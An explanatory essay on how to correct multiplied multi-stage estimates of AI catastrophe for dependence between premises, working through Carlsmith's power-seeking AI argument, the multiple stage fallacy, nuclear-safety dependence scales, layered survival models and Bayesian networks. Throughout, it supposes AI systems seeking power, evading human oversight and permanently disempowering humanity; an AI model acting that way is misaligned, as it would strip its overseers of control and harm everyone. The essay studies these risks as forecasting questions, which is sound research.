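# Correcting multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe for dependence and model uncertainty

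## How a staged estimate of AI catastrophe works and where it can go wrong

To make a staged estimate of AI catastrophe, a forecaster splits the path to catastrophe into successive premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. In a direct estimate, also called a holistic or gut estimate, the forecaster judges the chance of catastrophe as a whole. With staged estimates, two people who disagree on the total can compare their numbers premise by premise to find where they differ. But the product gets smaller with each added fraction, and errors in the same direction compound. Critics therefore suspect that staged estimates tend to be too low, and there are several proposals for correcting them.

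*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) works through one such estimate in detail. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether humans will permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that seek it for themselves, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand well enough what they would gain from having power over humans. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

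### The six premises

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
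| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The inputs are personal judgements, and he gives a few words of reasoning for each. The 65% on feasibility rests on forecasts of AI progress that he does not defend in the report. The 20% he leaves for weak incentives mostly covers worlds where collections of specialised systems do the work and a planning agent turns out not to be very useful. He expects a *fully* aligned system to be very difficult to build, but a system only has to behave well on the inputs it meets, and he thinks selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with that. He expects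 smaller accidents to come before any trillion-dollar failure, so premise 4 requires that people respond to those accidents inadequately. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far less than the disempowerment of everyone.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he gave no new premise probabilities, so readers cannot tell which ones he changed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote in 2025 of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future, this time without saying by when. He has shown his working only for the 2021 figures.

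### What the multiplication assumes

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For six premises $A_1, \dots, A_6$,

$$P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_6) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1 \wedge A_2)\cdots P(A_6 \mid A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_5).$$

Every factor after $P(A_1)$ is a conditional probability, the probability of a premise given that all the earlier premises are true. A marginal probability is the probability of a premise when nothing is assumed about the others. The two differ when premises are dependent, meaning that learning one is true changes the probability of another. Multiplying marginal probabilities therefore generally gives the wrong answer unless the premises are independent.

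There is a small example of dependence inside Carlsmith's own numbers. In an appendix he reruns the argument without the incentives premise, and there he gives the alignment-difficulty premise 35% instead of 40%. His reason is that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one has more trouble looking attractive enough to deploy. The two figures together imply a third. If incentives are strong with probability 0.80, then

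$$0.35 = 0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times x,$$

which gives $x = 0.15$. So on his numbers, the alignment-difficulty premise has a 15% chance of being true where incentives are weak and a 40% chance where they are strong. A forecaster who carelessly put the 35% into the six-premise product would get 4.5% instead of 5.1%. That is a minor slip in this case, though the same slip at several stages would cost more.

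Adjusting a probability through its log-odds keeps the result between 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above, and has no upper or lower limit. For example, the 40% on premise 3 has a log-odds of $\ln(0.40/0.60) = -0.41$. Adding 1 to represent a piece of evidence in the premise's favour gives 0.59, which converts back to 64%. The same shift raises the 95% on premise 6 only to 98%, whereas adding the same 24 percentage points would raise it to 119%.

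### The multiple stage fallacy

The standard criticism of staged estimates comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. His main example is a forecast of the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win it, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while traders on prediction markets gave him about 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to name a pattern that combines three separate faults. Someone lists stages, assigns each a probability, multiplies, and gets a small number for an event that may not be unlikely.

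A forecaster judging a late stage has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has happened, and ask what else would be true of it. Forecasters can update too little when they do this. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had just won a string of contests nearly everyone expected him to lose. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing the rule doesn't solve the problem, because people update less on a surprise they imagine than on one they live through.

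The Trump case is decent but imperfect evidence for this. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. By March the traders also knew by what margins Trump had passed four stages and against which rivals, whereas Silver's 50% figures had to cover every way he could have got that far.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the point to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if the first one or two stages on a list written in advance occur, some underlying force is probably driving all of the stages, so the later conditional probabilities should rise sharply. Carlsmith agreed with the general point in his replies and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of AI damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than his 40%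 reflects. How far such a correction moves the 5.1% depends on how strong the links are and how much of them his conditional numbers already include.

**Omitted routes.** Multiplying the stages gives the probability that *all* of them happen. If the outcome can also come about another way, its probability is higher. Yudkowsky didn't think this fault mattered much in Silver's forecast, but the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, which restates his argument, gives an example of it. Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which never took place because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth.

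**Middling probabilities.** People tend to avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, so every stage they add lowers the product, whether or not the stage is a real obstacle. As an illustration, ten stages multiply to 11% at 0.8 each, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. Someone who believes 0.95 but says 0.8 at every stage, out of modesty, makes a likely event look unlikely, though none of the individual numbers looks odd. Yudkowsky thinks readers who have learned to fear overconfidence are especially prone to this error. To match the 74% from the prediction markets, a forecaster would have needed something like 90% on Trump collecting the delegates and 80% on the convention, which would have sounded rash without a market to point to. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

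According to Soares's formula for this fault, a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ stages drifts towards an answer of 1 in $2^n$, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worried that it mostly reflects the format. The match is some evidence for this, but weak evidence, because anybody whose considered view was 5% would give the same number, and Carlsmith's inputs range from 40% to 95%, so they are not all close to 50%.

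Soares's own estimates are a better example. On Carlsmith's three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. On the six-premise version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He put the incentives premise at 100%, so that extra requirement cannot account for the gap, which comes from how he judged the other premises. These are one person's quick estimates, but splitting the argument still lowered his result by eight percentage points even though he was on guard against the effect.

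### In defence of staging

These problems don't affect the chain rule, which is exact. If the conditional probabilities are right and the stages are necessary, the product is right, however many stages there are. The word "fallacy" therefore refers to mistakes people make when they estimate in stages, and a critic of a particular estimate still has to show that the estimate contains them.

Jeff Kaufman made this reply in defense of his own staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Yudkowsky had cited that estimate as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, that he knew of no significant alternative route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He conceded that it is really hard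 to put yourself in the position of someone who has watched the earlier stages happen, and he counts that as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first attempt had so many "something else goes wrong" entries that together they came to a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a second version.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that working through the steps helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long or difficult a project will be. Businesses estimate what share of visitors will buy by multiplying the rates for each step, which he says works much better than guessing the total. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported that a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled its top forecasters breaking questions into stages all the time.

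This is fair evidence that staging can work, but it comes from easier cases, where a business can measure each step or a tournament forecaster soon learns whether the answer was right. Nobody has such data on the disempowerment of humanity. Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning in stages, but he bases this on one election and one disputed estimate about cryonics. Kaufman's request for more examples, of both successes and failures, seems right.

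Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go a particular way. His extreme example, from an exchange with Soares, is the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be eaten by a shark while lightning strikes you. Anyone assessing that prediction should break it into parts and multiply. He thinks arguments really are conjunctive to some degree, and that a good formulation shows that degree and no more. If some underlying factor ties the premises together, the formulation should name it. For example, if the outcome depended mainly on whether Trump was an effective campaigner, the forecast should have included that question.

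Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate as easily as listing many stages can deflate it, a point made in the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. This can happen because few people can tell a 1% route from a 5% one by introspection. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, while ten at 1% each give just under 10%.

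### Carlsmith's own warnings and checks

Carlsmith anticipated most of this. Alongside his numbers, he warned that readers may fail to imagine updating on earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that the total may depend too much on the number of premises, and that the conclusion might be true even if some premises are false. He accepts the last point outright and calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, someone might deploy a misaligned one by accident, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power.

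Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for the omitted routes, an adjustment he called unprincipled. In his replies to Soares, he doubted that such scenarios carry anything close to half of the total risk. If they carried exactly half, the 5.1% would double to 10.3%, so his view implies a correction well short of doubling.

Carlsmith added the appendix with the shorter version to test whether the number of premises affected his estimate. It puts feasibility at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35%, and catastrophic disempowerment at 20%. He reports the result as about 5% again. The shorter version drops a requirement, so it should be at least as probable as the six-premise version, which comes to 5.1%. Its exact product is 4.6%, but the gap is small enough to put down to rounding. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Carlsmith says he was used to thinking in terms of the six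 premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias. Shorter versions are more informative when someone treats them as rival models and estimates their probabilities separately.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in negated form, as a list of ways for humanity to be fine. In the six-premise version, each probability is 100% minus the original (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%), and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95%. He meant this as a check on framing, in case people feel it is more virtuous to give any claim a low probability. Soares replied that it does not correct for the number of stages. The negated argument needs only one of its premises to hold, so answers near 50% still push the chance of catastrophe down towards 1 in 64, as they did in the original argument.

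As a test, Soares wanted an argument in which *survival* requires several things at once. His example required at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. At 50%, 75% and 60%, figures he chose only for illustration, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three. This objection, that the estimate omits other routes to the outcome, is as fair against a staged estimate of survival as against one of catastrophe.

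The estimate is unstable even when its structure stays the same. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. He also had two broader doubts that favor a lower number: detailed visions of the future like this one are generally wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

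Analysts can correct for too little updating by modeling the dependence between premises explicitly, for instance with a common factor that makes several of them more or less likely together. A leak term addresses omitted routes by adding the probability that catastrophe comes by a path the model does not list. To address middling probabilities, analysts can average over rival models that divide the argument into different numbers of stages, and compare the product with a direct estimate, which has no stages to multiply.

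## When dependence between stages changes the answer

A staged estimate already accounts for dependence between premises if every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. Correcting the product for dependence would then count the same links twice. The estimate does need correcting if the forecaster multiplied marginal probabilities, or if she tried to imagine the earlier premises being true but updated too little.

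Carlsmith's estimates can illustrate the double counting. Given premises 1 to 3, the chance of humanity's disempowerment is 26%, which is the 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage times the 40% chance that the power-seeking behind it grows into disempowerment. Given premise 4 as well, the chance is 40%, so learning of the damage raises the odds of disempowerment from 0.35 to 0.67, a factor of 1.9. Suppose a reader notices that damage and disempowerment tend to go together, and multiplies the odds on premise 5 by 1.9 to allow for it. The probability of premise 5 rises to 56% and the total to 7.2%. This counts the damage twice, because Carlsmith's 40% is already conditional on the damage.

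The wording of a premise often shows whether its probability should be conditional or marginal. Premise 5 is about the power-seeking in premise 4, so it can't be true unless premise 4 is. Its marginal probability is the product of Carlsmith's first five figures, 5.4%, so the 40% he gives it only makes sense as a conditional probability. He also labels his figures as conditional, so a critic can't accuse him of multiplying marginal probabilities, but can still argue that he updated too little on the earlier premises. His two figures for alignment difficulty (15% where incentives are weak, 40% where they are strong) show that he updates noticeably on at least one earlier premise, but not whether he updates enough on the others.

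### The range that marginal probabilities allow

If a forecaster has only marginal probabilities, the answer could be almost anything. Take two premises at 40% each. The chance that both are true is 40% if they always occur together, 16% if they are independent, and zero if each excludes the other. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet gave the general limits. For $n$ premises with marginal probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, whatever the dependence between them,

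$$\max\Big(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n).$$

The chance that all the premises are true can't exceed the chance that the least likely one is true, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of each premise's chance of being false, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. For six premises at 95% each, the sum is 30%, so the chance that all six are true is at least 70%. For Carlsmith's six, the sum is 215%, so the lower limit is zero.

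If his figures were marginals, the total could lie anywhere from 0% to 40%. It would be 40% if premises 3 and 5 were true in exactly the same worlds and the other four were true in all of those worlds. It would be zero if, for example, premises 3 and 5 were never true together. Positive dependence narrows the range. If the truth of earlier premises never makes a later one less likely, each conditional probability is at least as high as the corresponding marginal, and the total is between 5.1% and 40%. The top of that range is still nearly eight times the bottom, and the marginals alone don't determine where in it the total falls.

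### A dependence scale from nuclear safety

Engineers who estimate accident risks at nuclear plants have the same problem with human error. A technician who sets one instrument wrongly may have misread the instructions, and is then more likely to set the next one wrongly too. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) deals with this using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst starts with $N$, the probability of an error on the second task considered in isolation, then judges which of five levels of dependence applies to the two tasks. Each level has a formula for the probability of the second error given the first.

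The formulas are Swain and Guttmann's. The other columns illustrate them with premises 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's argument and leave the other four premises unchanged.

| Dependence | Formula | Premise 4 ($N$ = 65%) | Premise 5 ($N$ = 40%) | Product of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 67% | 43% | 5.7% |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 70% | 49% | 6.7% |
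| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 82.5% | 70% | 11.4% |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

Each formula raises $N$ by a fixed share of the gap between $N$ and 1: one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate, and one half at high. A rare error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in isolation rises to about 5% at low dependence, which is about fifty times higher. Carlsmith's premises start at 40% and 65%, so they have far less room to rise, and low and moderate dependence raise his total only to 5.7% and 6.7%.

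The table links premise 4 to premise 3 as well as premise 5 to premise 4. Carlsmith has said he might revise only premise 5. Adjusting that premise alone gives 5.5%, 6.2%, 9.0% and 12.8% at the four levels above zero.

Borrowing the scale is problematic because it expects a probability for the second event in isolation, while Carlsmith's figures are conditional. If he conditioned properly, every row below the top one counts the dependence twice, but if he hardly updated at all, the rows show roughly how much the omission could change the estimate.

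The upper levels also fail when used to correct marginal probabilities. If premises 4 and 5 had marginals of 65% and 40%, the probability that both are true couldn't exceed 40%. But high dependence puts premise 5 at 70% given premise 4, which makes the joint probability 45.5% (70% of 65%). So a forecaster who picks that level also raises her overall probability for premise 5, even if she doesn't mean to. The problem doesn't arise when the two errors are about equally rare.

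The choice of dependence level matters most. Moving from moderate to high dependence raises the total from 6.7% to 11.4%. In a power plant, an analyst can choose the level by looking at whether the same person does both tasks and how close together the tasks are in time and place. Nobody has comparable guidance for premises about AI.

### Overlapping layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the staged argument around. They list four things that could save humanity and multiply the probabilities that each one fails:

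- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Cappelen and colleagues call this a Swiss cheese model because it treats safety measures as slices with holes, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Each factor is the chance that a layer fails given that all the earlier ones have failed. A "moderate optimist" who gives every layer a 50% chance of success gets $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. Giving every layer 90% yields 0.01%, and giving every layer 10% yields 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Their totals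 aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, because they use a time frame of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

They describe the challenges facing the four layers as "structurally independent", but later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap to some extent. Alignment and oversight both rely on fallible people and tools, and a system in strategic conflict with humanity is harder to align and harder to control. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if the last factor, the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, accounts for this overlap. However, someone who assumed the layers were independent might set that factor too low.

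Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tries to work out how much too low. He divides oversight into methods that rely on AI and methods that don't. AI will probably be the best tool for watching other AI, but only if the AI doing the watching is itself aligned, so he gives AI-based oversight no chance once alignment has failed. He has no reason to think either group of methods more likely than the other, so he assigns each half of oversight's 50%. Removing the AI-based half leaves 25%. Oversight then fails with a probability of 75%, and the risk becomes

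$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.375\%.$$

Going from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. Grossi calls it "roughly a 33% increase", but the difference is a third of the new figure, not the old one. He then adds that a research ban is a crude way of controlling dangerous systems, so he divides oversight into three equal parts: methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and methods that need neither. If alignment and the ban have both failed, only a third of oversight's 50% chance of working remains, and the risk comes to 10.4%.

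The equal shares come from the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Grossi notes that the principle is controversial. One standard objection is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If he had listed five methods that need neither alignment nor a ban, instead of one, five sevenths of the 50% would remain and the risk would be 8.0%.

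The 50% that Cappelen and colleagues use is already the chance of successful oversight *given that alignment has failed*. A more basic problem is that Grossi treats this figure as the chance of successful oversight in general, then conditions on the failure of alignment.

Grossi's conclusion doesn't follow even if oversight in general has a 50% chance. Suppose that, among worlds where both plateaus have failed, alignment also has a 50% chance. Dividing oversight's 50% equally gives 25% to AI-based methods and 25% to the rest. Grossi says the rest is what Cappelen and colleagues mean by oversight, which by their definition occurs only where alignment fails. Alignment fails in half of these worlds, so the whole 25% falls within that half. The chance of oversight there is therefore 25/50, or 50%, which brings the risk back to 6.25%.

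Grossi's 25% figure requires oversight without AI to be equally likely whether alignment succeeds or fails. That may be a sensible assumption on a broader definition of oversight, but it doesn't follow from indifference between the two groups of methods. He also writes that aligned AI would provide oversight with certainty. Combined with a 50% chance of alignment and an equal division between the two groups, this would make oversight certain and the risk zero, so his assumptions can't all be true.

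His assumption that AI-based oversight has no chance is also doubtful. In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a suggestion from the philosopher Leonard Dung that humanity might survive among many powerful AI systems because the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. They connect this to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. If alignment can fail in some systems and succeed in others, AI-based oversight still has some chance of working.

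Grossi is still right that anyone estimating the last layer should picture a world where alignment has failed and ask which methods of oversight would still work in it. A forecaster who had given oversight a 50% chance of working before doing this might drop to 30%, which would raise her total risk from 6.25% to 8.75%. With the first three layers at 50%, this link can at most double the risk to 12.5%, if oversight is certain to fail.

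Links between layers can also lower the risk, so correcting for dependence doesn't always raise the total. Grossi describes a failed ban that makes things worse because funding for research dries up, AI becomes extremely powerful anyway by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. By contrast, in a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Better oversight makes a ban less likely in that scenario, and by the same reasoning a serious failure of oversight could make a ban more likely. Similarly, the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's premise 5 would show that AI systems are dangerous and that earlier responses were inadequate, but it would also give people their strongest reason yet to fight back.

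### Is it enough to say that one conditions?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy when he made his own staged estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways this might not happen and gave each a probability, assuming the others had failed.

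| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training produces aligned systems | 70% | 27% |
| 3. Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

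He argued in his defence that his probabilities were explicitly conditional. Even if people build misaligned agents and get no warning, he wrote, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, in which Trump would very likely pass every stage if he passed the first three. He also pointed out that people make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

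Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that someone can believe he is conditioning without doing so. His best evidence is the list of reasons that Bentham's Bulldog gave for stage 3. One was that developers can direct an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. But stage 3 only matters if stage 2 has failed, and developers had already tried reinforcement learning in stage 2. Harms finds similar repetition in the appeals to interpretability (research on what happens inside a model) and to training in many different environments. He had expected a reason that would still hold after stage 2 failed, such as confidence that many talented researchers would invent something new.

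Stage 5 has the same fault. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. But by stage 5, people have either failed to notice the danger or failed to stop it, so the AI has much less need to hide them. Harms asks why a superintelligence in that position couldn't experiment in the open.

Harms also objects to a remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. An outside view judges a case by the record of similar cases, without going into its details. Harms imagines estimating humanity's survival year by year for a century. The forecaster knows little about 2093, so 99% seems a reasonable chance of surviving it. Applied to every year, that figure gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. But people who had lived alongside superintelligence until 2092 would have learned a great deal about whether it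 was safe, and the flat 99% doesn't reflect that. Updating too little makes the risk look too *high* in this example, because the yearly chances are multiplied to give the chance of survival.

Harms at first thought stage 2 was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that much of his criticism of that stage might then fail, and added a note to the essay. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if stage 2 covers all current alignment methods, its failure rules out more of the reasons for optimism at stage 3.

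Harms points out that the shutdown in stage 4 requires five things: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, well short of 60%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, replied that if catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, safety needs only one thing to go right. That is true of the five stages taken together, but any one stage can still have several requirements. A better reply is that Harms's 33% is open to his own criticism of the 2.6%. He is now multiplying stages himself, even though people who are frightened enough to band together are also more likely to win and to keep a ban in place.

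Harms doesn't offer replacement probabilities, so the effect of stronger updating has to be an illustration:

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.6% |
| Stage 5 falls from 20% to 5% | 3.1% |
| Stage 4 falls from 60% to 33% | 4.4% |
| Stage 3 falls from 70% to 40% | 5.2% |
| Moderate dependence on the THERP scale, stages 3 to 5 | 4.3% |
| High dependence on the THERP scale, stages 3 to 5 | 11.1% |

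The last two rows apply the THERP formulas to the chance that each protection *fails*. Stage 5 matters least because that chance was already 80%, while stage 3 matters more because it started at only 30%, and doubling it doubles the total.

Harms's general argument is stronger. Bentham's Bulldog said that his estimates were conditional on the earlier stages failing, but some of his reasons apply only if those stages hadn't failed. A forecaster can check for this mistake by crossing out any reasons for each late-stage estimate that the earlier failures would undermine, then asking whether she still believes the estimate. The check doesn't show what the new estimate should be. Some of the reasons for the stage 3 estimate remain after it, including the hope that AI systems will help with alignment research, though Harms doubts that anyone could trust the results.

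The contrast with Trump is also partly convincing, because his popularity affected every stage of the nomination, whereas each link in the AI case seems to connect only some of the stages. The difficulty of alignment connects stages 2 and 3, and political willingness to stop connects stages 1 and 4. A common factor could still affect most of the stages, but it would be surprising if the failure of one protection made all the others certain to fail.

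Harms would replace the five stages with two, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. He suggests that anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. The five-stage estimate implies a 2.9% risk at that point, and raising it to 5% would bring the total risk to 4.5%. With two stages, a forecaster can't count the same reason for optimism twice. But the two men disagree mostly about whether present training methods work, and the two-stage version has no separate probability for that.

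## Building a Bayesian network for the chain

To build a Bayesian network, a forecaster has to write down why the later probabilities in a chain should rise together, whereas a dependence scale such as THERP raises them without giving a reason. She draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second, and gives every node a table of conditional probabilities. The diagram and the tables together fix the probability of every combination of outcomes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method in the 1980s, and people have since used it for medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis.

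### From premises to tables

The forecaster starts by choosing the variables. Each variable needs states that don't overlap, and someone looking back from 2070 should be able to tell which one occurred. For Carlsmith's argument, the simplest choice is one true-or-false variable per premise. Premise 3 might work better as two variables, because it compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how attractive the unsafe ones look.

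Next come the arrows. Carlsmith thinks weak incentives would make a misaligned system less attractive to deploy, so an arrow should run from the incentives premise to the alignment-difficulty premise, which makes incentives a *parent* of alignment difficulty. Arrows can't form a loop. Leaving an arrow out is a real assumption, because once the forecaster knows the states of a variable's parents, nothing else earlier in the diagram may change its probability. The probability of any combination of states is then

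$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i).$$

This is the chain rule again, with each variable conditioned only on its parents.

Filling in the tables takes most of the effort. A true-or-false variable with $k$ true-or-false parents needs $2^k$ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. If Carlsmith's six premises form a chain, with an arrow from each to the next, the tables hold 11 probabilities, with one for premise 1 and two for each of the others. Five of the 11 are the probabilities that a premise is true when the one before it is false. If every premise presupposes the one before, those five are zero. The other six are Carlsmith's figures, which multiply to 5.1%.

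Extra arrows between the premises don't change this. With an arrow from every premise to every later one, the tables hold $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63$ numbers, but the probability that all six premises are true still depends only on the same six conditional probabilities, each for one premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Redrawing the argument as a network therefore doesn't correct the estimate. To change it, the forecaster has to add something that the product left out, such as another variable or a route to catastrophe on which one of the premises is false.

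Carlsmith's incentives premise can illustrate such a route. His product assigns no risk to worlds with weak incentives, though his figures imply a 15% chance that the alignment-difficulty premise is true there. Suppose the network lets the argument continue from weak incentives at that 15%, with premises 4 to 6 unchanged. The extra route adds

$$0.65 \times 0.20 \times 0.15 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.5\%,$$

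which brings the total to 5.6%. The correction is small, but it needs no new estimate for premise 3.

### Adding a common factor

Premises 3, 4 and 5 might all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. If it is very hard, safe systems are difficult to build, deployed systems do more damage, and people have more trouble stopping them. To illustrate this, we can add a variable for the difficulty of control with two states, "hard" and "easy", each with a probability of 0.5, and draw arrows from it to the three premises. The probabilities in the "hard" and "easy" columns are invented, but they average to the figures in the running example.

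| Premise | If hard | If easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.4165 | 0.0045 | 0.2105 |

The three premises are independent within each kind of world, so the last row gives the product of the rows above it for each kind, and its final entry is the average of the two products. Premises 1, 2 and 6 have no arrow from the new variable and contribute $0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.494$. The total is $0.494 \times 0.2105 = 10.4\%$, about twice the original 5.1%, although the average probability of each of the three premises is unchanged. Almost all of the risk comes from the hard worlds, where it is 20.6%, compared with 0.2% in the easy worlds.

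In Carlsmith's report, premise 5 can't be true unless premise 4 is. The example needs a looser reading, in which premise 5 means that AI systems *would* get past human attempts to stop them if they sought power on that scale. This could be true even if they never sought it.

The conditional probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. Learning that premise 3 is true makes a hard world much more likely:

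$$P(\text{hard} \mid 3) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.40} = 0.875.$$

Premise 4 is then more likely as well:

$$P(4 \mid 3) = 0.875 \times 0.85 + 0.125 \times 0.45 = 0.80.$$

If premise 4 is also true, the probability of a hard world rises to 0.93, and premise 5 has a probability of $0.93 \times 0.70 + 0.07 \times 0.10 = 0.66$. A forecaster who put 0.40, 0.80 and 0.66 into Carlsmith's six-premise product would get the same 10.4% without a network.

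The network gives her easier questions to answer. To judge premise 5 directly, she has to update on four earlier premises at once. With the common factor, she only has to estimate how likely premise 5 is in a hard world and in an easy one, and she can then calculate the update. She can still get those two numbers wrong, and she also has to estimate how likely a hard world is.

The total is very sensitive to the gaps between the two columns. If each gap were half as wide, premises 3 and 5 would each be 0.55 in a hard world and 0.25 in an easy one, and premise 4 would be 0.75 and 0.55. The averages would stay the same, but the total would fall to 6.5%. Halving the gaps removes three quarters of the increase, because the increase comes from multiplying one gap by another. The factor can also lower the total. If hard worlds frightened people into a much stronger response, premise 5 might be 0.10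 in a hard world and 0.70 in an easy one, and the total would be 2.2%.

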